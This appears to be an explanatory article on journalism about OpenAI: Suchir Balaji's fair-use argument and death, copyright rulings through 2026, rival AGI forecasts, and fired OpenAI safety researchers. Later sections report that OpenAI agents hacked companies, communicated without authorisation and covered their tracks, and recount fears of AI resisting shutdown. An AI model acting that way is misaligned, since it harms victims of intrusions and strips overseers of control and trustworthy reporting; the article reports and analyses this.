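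He spent little time on the second factor, the nature of the work. The law protects creative writing more strongly than factual writing, and the internet contains both, but most of it has some protection.

Balaji used mathematics to analyze the third factor, how much of the work was used. Developers copy entire works as input, but almost nothing in a model's output looks copied. Balaji argued that copyright protects an author's creative choices as well as the exact words, and he tried to measure how many of those choices remain in the output.

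His measure was entropy, which is the unpredictability of text in bits. If a reader could always guess the next letter, the entropy would be zero. Let $X$ be the training data and $Y$ the model's output. $H(X)$ is the entropy of the training data, and $H(Y)$ is the entropy of the output across all the datasets the model might have learned from. $H(Y \mid X)$ is the entropy that remains in the output once the training data is fixed. The share of the training data's information that reaches the output, which he called relative mutual information (RMI), is then:

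$$\mathrm{RMI} = \frac{H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)}{H(X)}$$

$H(Y)$ is impossible to calculate in practice. If it is at least as large as $H(X)$, however, it drops out and leaves a lower bound:

$$\mathrm{RMI} \geq 1 - \frac{H(Y \mid X)}{H(X)}$$

Balaji took the entropy of English to be about 0.95 bits per character, so a chatbot whose answers had an entropy of 0.19 bits per character would score at least 80 percent. He estimated scores between 73 and 94 percent for a few sample ChatGPT answers.

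These percentages deserve little weight. They depend on the assumption that $H(Y)$ is at least as large as $H(X)$, which Balaji admitted may fail for models trained with human feedback, where people's judgements steer the model towards preferred answers. ChatGPT was trained this way, and he thought this was the main reason its answers were so predictable. Predictable text also need not contain anybody's creative choices. If a chatbot always names Paris as the capital of France, its answer has very low entropy but contains nothing that copyright protects. Balaji called the analysis "pretty rough" and relied only on the weaker conclusion that the amount taken was not trivial.

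Balaji put the same idea more simply in Metz's story, saying that a chatbot's answers do not exactly copy its training text but are "also not fundamentally novel" (reposted by chatainews, 2024).

OpenAI replied that it trained on publicly available data "in a manner protected by fair use and related principles". It said long-standing precedents supported the practice, which it called fair to creators and critical for American competitiveness. Metz also quoted two outside lawyers. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, disagreed that generative AI services broke copyright law. Bradley Hulbert, an intellectual property lawyer, thought Congress should step in, as Harrison Dupré also reported in *Fair Misuse*. Hulbert later told Fortune that the essay read like the work of "a really smart non-lawyer" who lacked a thorough understanding of the subject. Another lawyer, speaking anonymously to the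 magazine, said it got the law wrong "in some fundamental ways". Neither lawyer, as quoted in Fortune, identified a specific mistake. The essay's argument about substitution does not depend on its mathematics, and judges have since disagreed over a very similar argument.

### Reporting on a company the Times was suing

The Times had been suing OpenAI and Microsoft for ten months when it published its interview with Balaji. Fortune (2024) reported that it sued after licensing talks broke down. Metz disclosed the suit in both of his stories. eDiscovery Today was still amused that Balaji had taken his account to a newspaper that was demanding billions of dollars from his old employer, and remarked that he "couldn't have found a more willing publication".

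On 18 November, less than four weeks later, the Times's lawyers asked the court to add Balaji and three others to the list of custodians, the people whose files are searched for evidence. They expected him to have "unique and relevant documents" about wilful infringement, according to Legal Dive. Wilful infringement can bring higher damages. They had already asked for eight other current or former OpenAI employees, including Sutskever and the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap.

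The objection to publishing the interview is fairly strong. The Times stood to gain if readers, and eventually jurors, came to believe that training on copyrighted work was illegal. It gave prominent space to a non-lawyer who believed this and had no new facts. Readers can learn of the conflict from the disclosure, but they cannot tell whether the paper would have run the same interview about a company it was not suing.

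Still, Balaji had helped assemble the data for GPT-4 and now thought the work was illegal, which was newsworthy regardless of who published it. He spoke on the record and put his reasoning on his website, where anyone could check it. Metz included OpenAI's reply and the view of a law professor who disagreed. Lawyers for a group of authors including the comedian Sarah Silverman also sought Balaji's records, as the Times did.

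A neutral outlet would have been hard to find. The Mercury News, which broke the news of Balaji's death, was also suing OpenAI, as it disclosed in a report carried by The Star. The Associated Press, which interviewed him soon after Metz did, had a licensing deal with the company. Neither eDiscovery Today nor Fortune alleged that Metz had worked with the Times's lawyers. Some of what he printed was awkward for those lawyers, because if Balaji had assumed in good faith that OpenAI could use any data it liked, that is poor evidence that the company knew it was breaking the law.

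On balance the Times was right to publish the Balaji story, but it is best read as an informed person's opinion. It is less valuable as evidence than the report of the hack, which established something the public had not known.

### Balaji's death

Police found Balaji, 26, dead in his San Francisco apartment on 26 November 2024. The city's medical examiner ruled the death a suicide. Schwartz and Garfinkle (2025) reported that the examiner's office confirmed this finding in February 2025, and that the police, who had investigated independently, said there was insufficient evidence of homicide and closed the case. His parents dispute the conclusion. They commissioned their own experts and sued the police for the full report.

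Balaji had told the Associated Press that he would "try to testify" in the strongest copyright cases, and he considered the Times's suit the most serious. He died before any lawyer deposed him.

### Where the law stands

In June 2025 two federal judges in California ruled for AI companies on fair use, for quite different reasons. In a case that authors had brought against Anthropic, William Alsup held that training a language model was "justified as a fair use" and called the technology "among the most transformative many of us will see in our lifetimes". Copyhype (2025) disputed that line, arguing that in copyright law a use is transformative only if it relates back to the original work, however remarkable the new product. Alsup did not extend fair use to the pirated books that Anthropic had kept in a permanent library.

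Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta two days later because the writers suing it had not produced evidence of harm to their market. He thought training without permission would be illegal in many other cases, since a model can flood a market with competing works even if it copies none of them closely. Alsup had dismissed that worry and compared it to complaining that schools teach children to write well. Lee, a law professor at Santa Clara University, told a Senate subcommittee in July 2025 that the question had divided federal judges as well as the parties (Lee 2025).

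The point about substitution in Balaji's essay is close to Chhabria's reasoning. But in these rulings both judges refused to count the loss of a fee for training as a harm, which weakens his point about lost licence fees.

The first appeals court ruling came on 29 September 2026. ROSS Intelligence, a start-up that has since gone bankrupt, had used headnotes from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's legal research service, to build a rival search tool. Headnotes are short summaries of the points of law in a judgment. The Third Circuit held that copyright protected the headnotes and rejected ROSS's fair use defence. The judges saw it as an "ordinary copyright case", according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'*.

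The Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, argued on its website that the decision should worry companies that make generative AI (Madigan, 2026). Authors Alliance (2026), a group that favours broad fair use, thinks the court got the law wrong. The ruling's reach is limited. ROSS's tool competed directly with Westlaw and did not generate text, and the trial judge stressed that the case before him involved only non-generative AI, according to Sag (2025). The Third Circuit drew the same distinction, and its decisions do not bind courts in New York, where the suits against OpenAI are pending.

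Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan has been hearing those suits together, about a dozen including the Times's, since April 2025. In September 2026 the parties asked him to decide the fair use question without a trial, and on 6 November he accepted 56 briefs from outsiders, according to *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026). Rijo (2026) reported that OpenAI published extracts from 20 briefs that supported it and accused the Times of seeking "an undeserved payday". Harfield (2026), also writing for the Copyright Alliance, counted a majority of the briefs on the copyright owners' side.

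The Justice Department sided with OpenAI, telling Stein that training on copyrighted texts should not expose developers to broad liability, according to Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, backed neither side. It thinks that training the models behind ChatGPT was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably is not. If Stein agreed with the foundation, the Times could lose on training, which Balaji had condemned, and still win on the use of web pages in answers.

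One of the main disputes is over Chhabria's theory of harm, now known as market dilution. Kang (2026), of Authors Alliance, called the theory novel and warned that a rule made for AI would end up applying beyond AI. The two sides finished their written arguments in late November 2026, according to Authors Guild's *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (2026), and Stein had yet to schedule a hearing.

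## 2025 and 2026: what the journalists say about AI risk

In the spring of 2025, Roose and Metz published nearly opposite forecasts in the Times, about two months apart. Roose expected an AI company to claim by 2027 at the latest that it had built AGI. Metz reported that many scientists thought AGI would need an idea no one had come up with yet.

### Roose's March 2025 column

Roose (2025), in *Powerful A.I. Is Coming. We're Not Ready*, wrote that AI systems had started to surpass people in areas such as maths, coding and medical diagnosis. He thought one or more companies would claim to have created AGI, probably in 2026 or 2027 and possibly sooner. He said people usually define AGI as a system that can do "almost all cognitive tasks a human can do". He expected arguments over whether it was real AGI, but thought they would mostly not matter because people would be losing their monopoly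 on human-level intelligence.

Roose forecast an announcement, which a company could make without having built such a machine, but he also seems to have expected the machine itself. He wrote that people should start preparing now even if AGI arrived "a decade later than I expect", in 2036 rather than 2026. AGIRecord, a site that tracks such predictions, treats this as a forecast of AGI in 2026 on its *Kevin Roose* page and lists it as open.

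Much of Roose's evidence was what insiders believed. In highlights from the column, which also ran as *Why I'm Feeling the A.G.I.*, he finds it disorienting that the people closest to the technology tend to be the most worried about how fast it is advancing. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI the year before, told him that expecting AGI within the decade had become "a near-consensus". Insiders see unreleased models before anyone else, but people who think AGI is near are also more likely to work on it, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds.

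Roose also argued that society was unprepared. He saw "no realistic plan at any level of government" for reducing the risks or capturing the benefits. The Trump administration wanted AI development to go faster, and he thought companies spending hundreds of billions of dollars were unlikely to slow down voluntarily. He accused sceptics of giving people a false sense of security. His case for preparing early is the strongest part of the column because it doesn't depend on his predicted dates being right.

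### Metz's case against AGI soon

Slashdot's *Why We're Unlikely to Get Artificial General Intelligence Any Time Soon* quotes long passages from the article Metz published that May. Metz's central claim, which he attributed to many scientists, was that neural networks only find patterns in data and that AGI would take something more. The missing idea "could arrive tomorrow", but the industry would then need years to develop it.

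Metz cited a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, an academic society, in which more than three-quarters of respondents thought current methods were unlikely to lead to AGI. Nick Frosst, a founder of the AI company Cohere, told him that today's systems predict the next word or pixel, which is "very different from what you and I do". The psychologist Steven Pinker called these systems "very impressive gadgets" and warned against magical thinking.

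Metz made much of the argument in his own voice, which is unusual for a news reporter. He wrote that claims that AGI would arrive soon rested on statistical extrapolation "and wishful thinking". He argued that benchmarks showed steady gains in maths and programming, but that these were a small part of what people do. Machines, in his account, struggled with the unexpected and typically repeated or enhanced what they had already seen.

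Some of this was weak even in 2025. A model produces one word at a time, but that sets no obvious limit on what it can work out along the way. Metz also wrote that there was no hard evidence that machines could do simpler things such as "recognizing irony or feeling empathy". Those are very different tests, because anyone can check whether a chatbot spots irony but nobody knows how to check whether it feels anything.

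The empathy example also shows how much the two men were talking past each other. A machine without feelings could still do almost all cognitive tasks, which would meet the definition of AGI in Roose's column. It would fail the stricter definition in the Times's news stories, which requires a machine to do anything the human brain can do. Metz himself wrote that identifying AGI was "essentially a matter of opinion".

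Metz had been similarly cautious about claims of catastrophe. His June 2023 Times explainer, *How Could A.I. Destroy Humanity?*, described what some people fear. Companies would give AI systems more and more autonomy and connect them to things like power grids and weapons, and the systems would then pursue their goals in unintended ways and resist being shut off. Metz wrote that the systems of the time could not destroy humanity. Early agents, programs that act on their own towards a goal, tended to get stuck in loops, though he acknowledged that researchers might fix this in time. He took the same position in his 2024 story about the hack.

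### The forecasts in late 2026

Agents now do more serious things than get stuck in loops. Over the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked into companies, communicated with each other without authorisation and tried to cover their tracks, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The most serious attack was on Hugging Face. After his conversation with Sydney in 2023, Roose had worried that AI systems might one day carry out dangerous acts themselves, and they did so a little over three years later.

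Metz's remark that machines mostly repeat or enhance what they have seen has also held up poorly. *Introducing Machine Gods* (Newton and Roose, 2026) describes software solving, in an afternoon, mathematical problems that had been open for decades. Solving such problems takes more than repeating known answers, though Metz could reply that maths, one of the areas where he had conceded steady progress, is still a small part of human ability.

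Roose has been more accurate about the pace of progress. His forecast of a company's announcement runs until the end of 2027. Metz's forecast is harder to score because he gave no date and thought AGI was partly a matter of opinion, but his article wrongly gave the impression that the technology's main limits were already apparent.

Roose's complaint about governments is somewhat out of date. California's 2025 whistleblower protections are a start, though they fall well short of a plan for AGI. He also underestimated how far the industry's public position might move. In July 2026 more than a thousand staff at leading AI companies signed a letter calling for slower development of the most advanced systems. NPR reported that some top executives had also called for a slowdown, though that is much easier for a company than slowing down.

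### Metz and the rationalists

Metz has also reported on the rationalists, who made AI catastrophe a subject of serious discussion. They are a loose movement, strongest around San Francisco, of people who try to reason more accurately. Many of them believe AI could wipe out humanity. Their favourite blog was Slate Star Codex, which a psychiatrist wrote under his first and middle names, Scott Alexander.

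Alexander took the blog down in June 2020 while Metz was preparing an article about it. He said the Times meant to print his full name, which he thought would put him at risk and interfere with treating his patients. The Times replied that when it reported on influential people, it aimed to give readers all the accurate and relevant information it could. Alexander revealed his surname, Siskind, when he started a new blog in January 2021.

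Metz's article, *Silicon Valley's Safe Space*, came out the next month. He presented the blog as a way to understand how people in the technology industry thought, and traced links between the rationalists and the laboratories DeepMind and OpenAI. He also wrote that Alexander had "aligned himself" in one post with Charles Murray, and described Murray as having proposed a link between race and IQ. Alexander replied that he had agreed with Murray about poverty in that post, and that Metz's wording implied he shared Murray's views on race. He thought the Times had misrepresented him in retaliation for his protest over his name.

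Alexander had a good case about that sentence. Most readers would assume that the alignment concerned race, because that was the only thing they learned about Murray from the sentence. The only public evidence of retaliation is the sequence of events. Metz's broader point, that this small movement had unusual influence on the companies building AI, has held up well. Three years later, Roose found that some of the former OpenAI employees behind the Right to Warn letter had ties to effective altruism, which overlaps heavily with the rationalists.

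Metz wrote about the movement again in August 2025, in *The Rise of Silicon Valley’s Techno-Religion*. The comparison with religion is popular, and Roose also made it in his next book.

### The AGI Chronicles

Roose's fourth book, *The AGI Chronicles*, came out in October 2026. He says he interviewed more than 150 insiders for it. Kirkus Reviews' *The AGI Chronicles* describes the book as a record of "the strangest decade in our history", in which computational statistics turned into AI. NPR's *Kevin Roose on the quasi-religious pursuit of artificial general intelligence* (2026) reports that the public had been hearing warnings about rogue AI for a few months, while the billionaires behind the technology had been fighting over the possibility for a decade or more.

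This makes the employees' complaints of 2024 look less like a revolt against companies that had never thought about danger. OpenAI's founders had feared what a single company might do with a superintelligence, but their own staff later accused OpenAI of racing to build one. Like the March 2025 column, the book relies on insiders, who are well placed to describe quarrels among executives but less obviously the right people to ask how dangerous AI is.

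Roose's language has become blunter. In the CBS News interview *Kevin Roose on AI*, published on 1 October, he said that "we are faced with very intelligent, charming sociopaths". The remark includes no probability or date that anyone could check later. In November he joined David Remnick, the New Yorker's editor, for The New Yorker Radio Hour's *Kevin Roose on a Year of A.I. Boom and Backlash*, which covered, among other subjects, local opposition to data centres, agents going rogue, and fears of job loss and human extinction.

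### The end of Hard Fork

By then Roose no longer worked for the Times. In June 2026 he announced that he would leave in August and that he and Newton would end Hard Fork, which they did that month. He called the paper "a great home" in his farewell essay but wrote, in a passage the blogger Manton Reece quoted, that he and Newton wanted "to start a company together, and build something we would own". Roush reported that Roose joked on social media that they still had "self-indulgent manifestos" to write. Roose now describes himself on his website as a contributing writer at The Atlantic.

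Roose and Newton each own half of the new company, Machine Gods Media, and Platformer remains a separate business. Their first product is Machine Gods, a twice-weekly video show and podcast about AI. According to Flynn and Fischer (2026), in *Kevin Roose and Casey Newton partner with NPR for new AI show*, NPR distributes the show, sells its advertising and plans to put it on the radio in early 2027. Newton said one attraction was that NPR reaches people who work on policy in Washington.

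Emerson Collective, the Hewlett Foundation and the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism have also given the company money, according to Newsroom America's *Casey Newton and Kevin Roose Launch 'Machine Gods' AI Podcast With NPR* (2026). The hosts say funders will not influence editorial decisions.

The move removed a conflict of interest for Roose, who no longer works for a company that is suing OpenAI. Newton's fiancé works at Anthropic, and that conflict matters more at a company that Newton half owns and that covers only AI than it did on a Times podcast.

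### AI realism

The promised manifesto appeared in Platformer on 22 October 2026, in the week of the launch. In it, Newton and Roose call their approach AI realism and place it between two camps. Sceptics, such as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the linguist Emily Bender, believe critical flaws will keep language models from anything like superintelligence. Accelerationists, whom they associate with the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and its Republican allies, want the government to advance and spread AI as fast as possible.

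They suggest that self-interest shapes both positions. An academic who has spent a career on other approaches to AI may not want this one to work, and an investor with a portfolio of AI companies may find any regulation intolerable. The "hundreds of millions of normal people" in between worry about jobs, their children's chatbots, deepfakes and nearby data centres, and have noticed that the miracles chief executives promised haven't arrived.

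Newton and Roose promise to take warnings of catastrophe seriously because the people making them have been "right about a lot of things for a long time". Newton was less receptive in June 2024, when he found the OpenAI employees' charges thin. Both admit to "doomer moments" but say they have always resisted being doomer journalists. They think coverage that offers only panic leaves people feeling hopeless and powerless. They want to ask what could go right as well as what is bad, and they offer "considered uncertainty" because they think neither dystopia nor utopia is inevitable.

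This is a sensible rule for journalists, though the way it divides the camps is a bit off. Sceptics make claims about what the technology can do and accelerationists about what governments should do, so the two are not opposite ends of one scale. Marcus, for example, doubts language models and has long argued for strict regulation. People who expect catastrophe have no camp of their own, even though the essay spends several paragraphs on how to cover their warnings. The argument from self-interest also applies to the writers, since a company that makes shows about AI does better when AI seems important.

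### The sceptics' reply

Newton had already criticised AI sceptics in December 2024, in the Platformer article *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*. He wrote that Marcus did not exactly say AI was "fake and sucks" but lent his academic credentials to people who thought so. He still found Marcus worth reading. According to Karpf's *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate*, Newton contrasted that camp with another that considered AI "real and dangerous", and argued that the second was basically right.

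In *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, Marcus conceded that some of Newton's essay was "dead-on" but called it one of Newton's most poorly considered. He complained that Newton had emailed him one afternoon and published about two hours after receiving his notes. Karpf himself held that AI is real but the hype is manufactured. In *the ai backlash backlash*, Read saw the essay as an early sign of a reaction against AI's critics, who had themselves been reacting to promises of economic transformation that did not come true on time.

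Disconnect's *Dismissing critics has “real and dangerous” consequences* made a deeper criticism, calling Newton an "establishment tech journalist" and arguing that people who challenge the industry's story are often shut out until the harm is too obvious to ignore. It also said the industry cultivates critics of its own who obscure the root of the problem. On this view, warning that AI may soon be powerful enough to end the world can also help advertise it.

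The manifesto comes closest to a reply. In it, Newton and Roose insist they will report both worry and excitement, and they call journalism "hollow and timid" when reporters cannot ask what might go right. The Hugging Face attack has also helped their case by making it difficult to argue that the danger was mostly marketing.

Disconnect's complaint still holds, because it is about who gets heard. Roose's 2024 story, his 2025 column and his book all draw heavily on current and former employees of AI companies. He and Newton are better criticised for depending on insiders, who tend to believe that AGI is coming and is what matters most, than for being too trusting of the companies, since many of Roose's sources were accusing their employers. The manifesto treats people who lose work to AI, or who live beside a data centre, as its audience rather than as sources.

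### The dismissed researchers

The second episode of Machine Gods again featured insiders. Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak had worked on safety at OpenAI until the company dismissed them and a colleague, Jasmine Wang, around the beginning of October 2026. None of the three responded to NPR's interview requests for its 9 October report, but Balesni and Korbak gave their first interview to the podcast two weeks later. According to the summary of Roose and Newton (2026), in *Fired OpenAI researchers say independent safety audits aren't going well*, they said OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests.

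OpenAI had let two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine internal records about the Hugging Face attack, and Altman promised in September to give outside evaluators more access. Balesni had helped investigate the attack, and Korbak was the technical contact for the outside groups. Balesni wrote on X that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. Korbak said that the company told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but that it did not say what he had done wrong or put anything in writing.

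Wang, by contrast, said OpenAI had fired her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed that access for her work and could not get the IT department to remove it afterwards. In a joint letter, the three urged OpenAI to keep working with outside researchers and to preserve people's ability to monitor what its models do. They warned that the firings were having a chilling effect on their former colleagues. Balesni also feared that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to cut ties with METR. METR declined to comment on the firings.

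OpenAI denied all of this. It told NPR that the three had broken its rules on sensitive information more than once, and that the problem went beyond their dealings with an outside evaluator. It said it agreed with their recommendations and would keep using outside evaluators. It also shared a memo in which an unnamed research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

Both accounts could be partly true. Korbak's job was to talk to METR, so OpenAI could hardly object to that, but he might still have told METR more than the company had authorised. OpenAI has not publicly described a specific disclosure by either man, and Balesni invited it to send them any specific concerns in writing. The dispute closely resembles the one over Aschenbrenner's dismissal in 2024.
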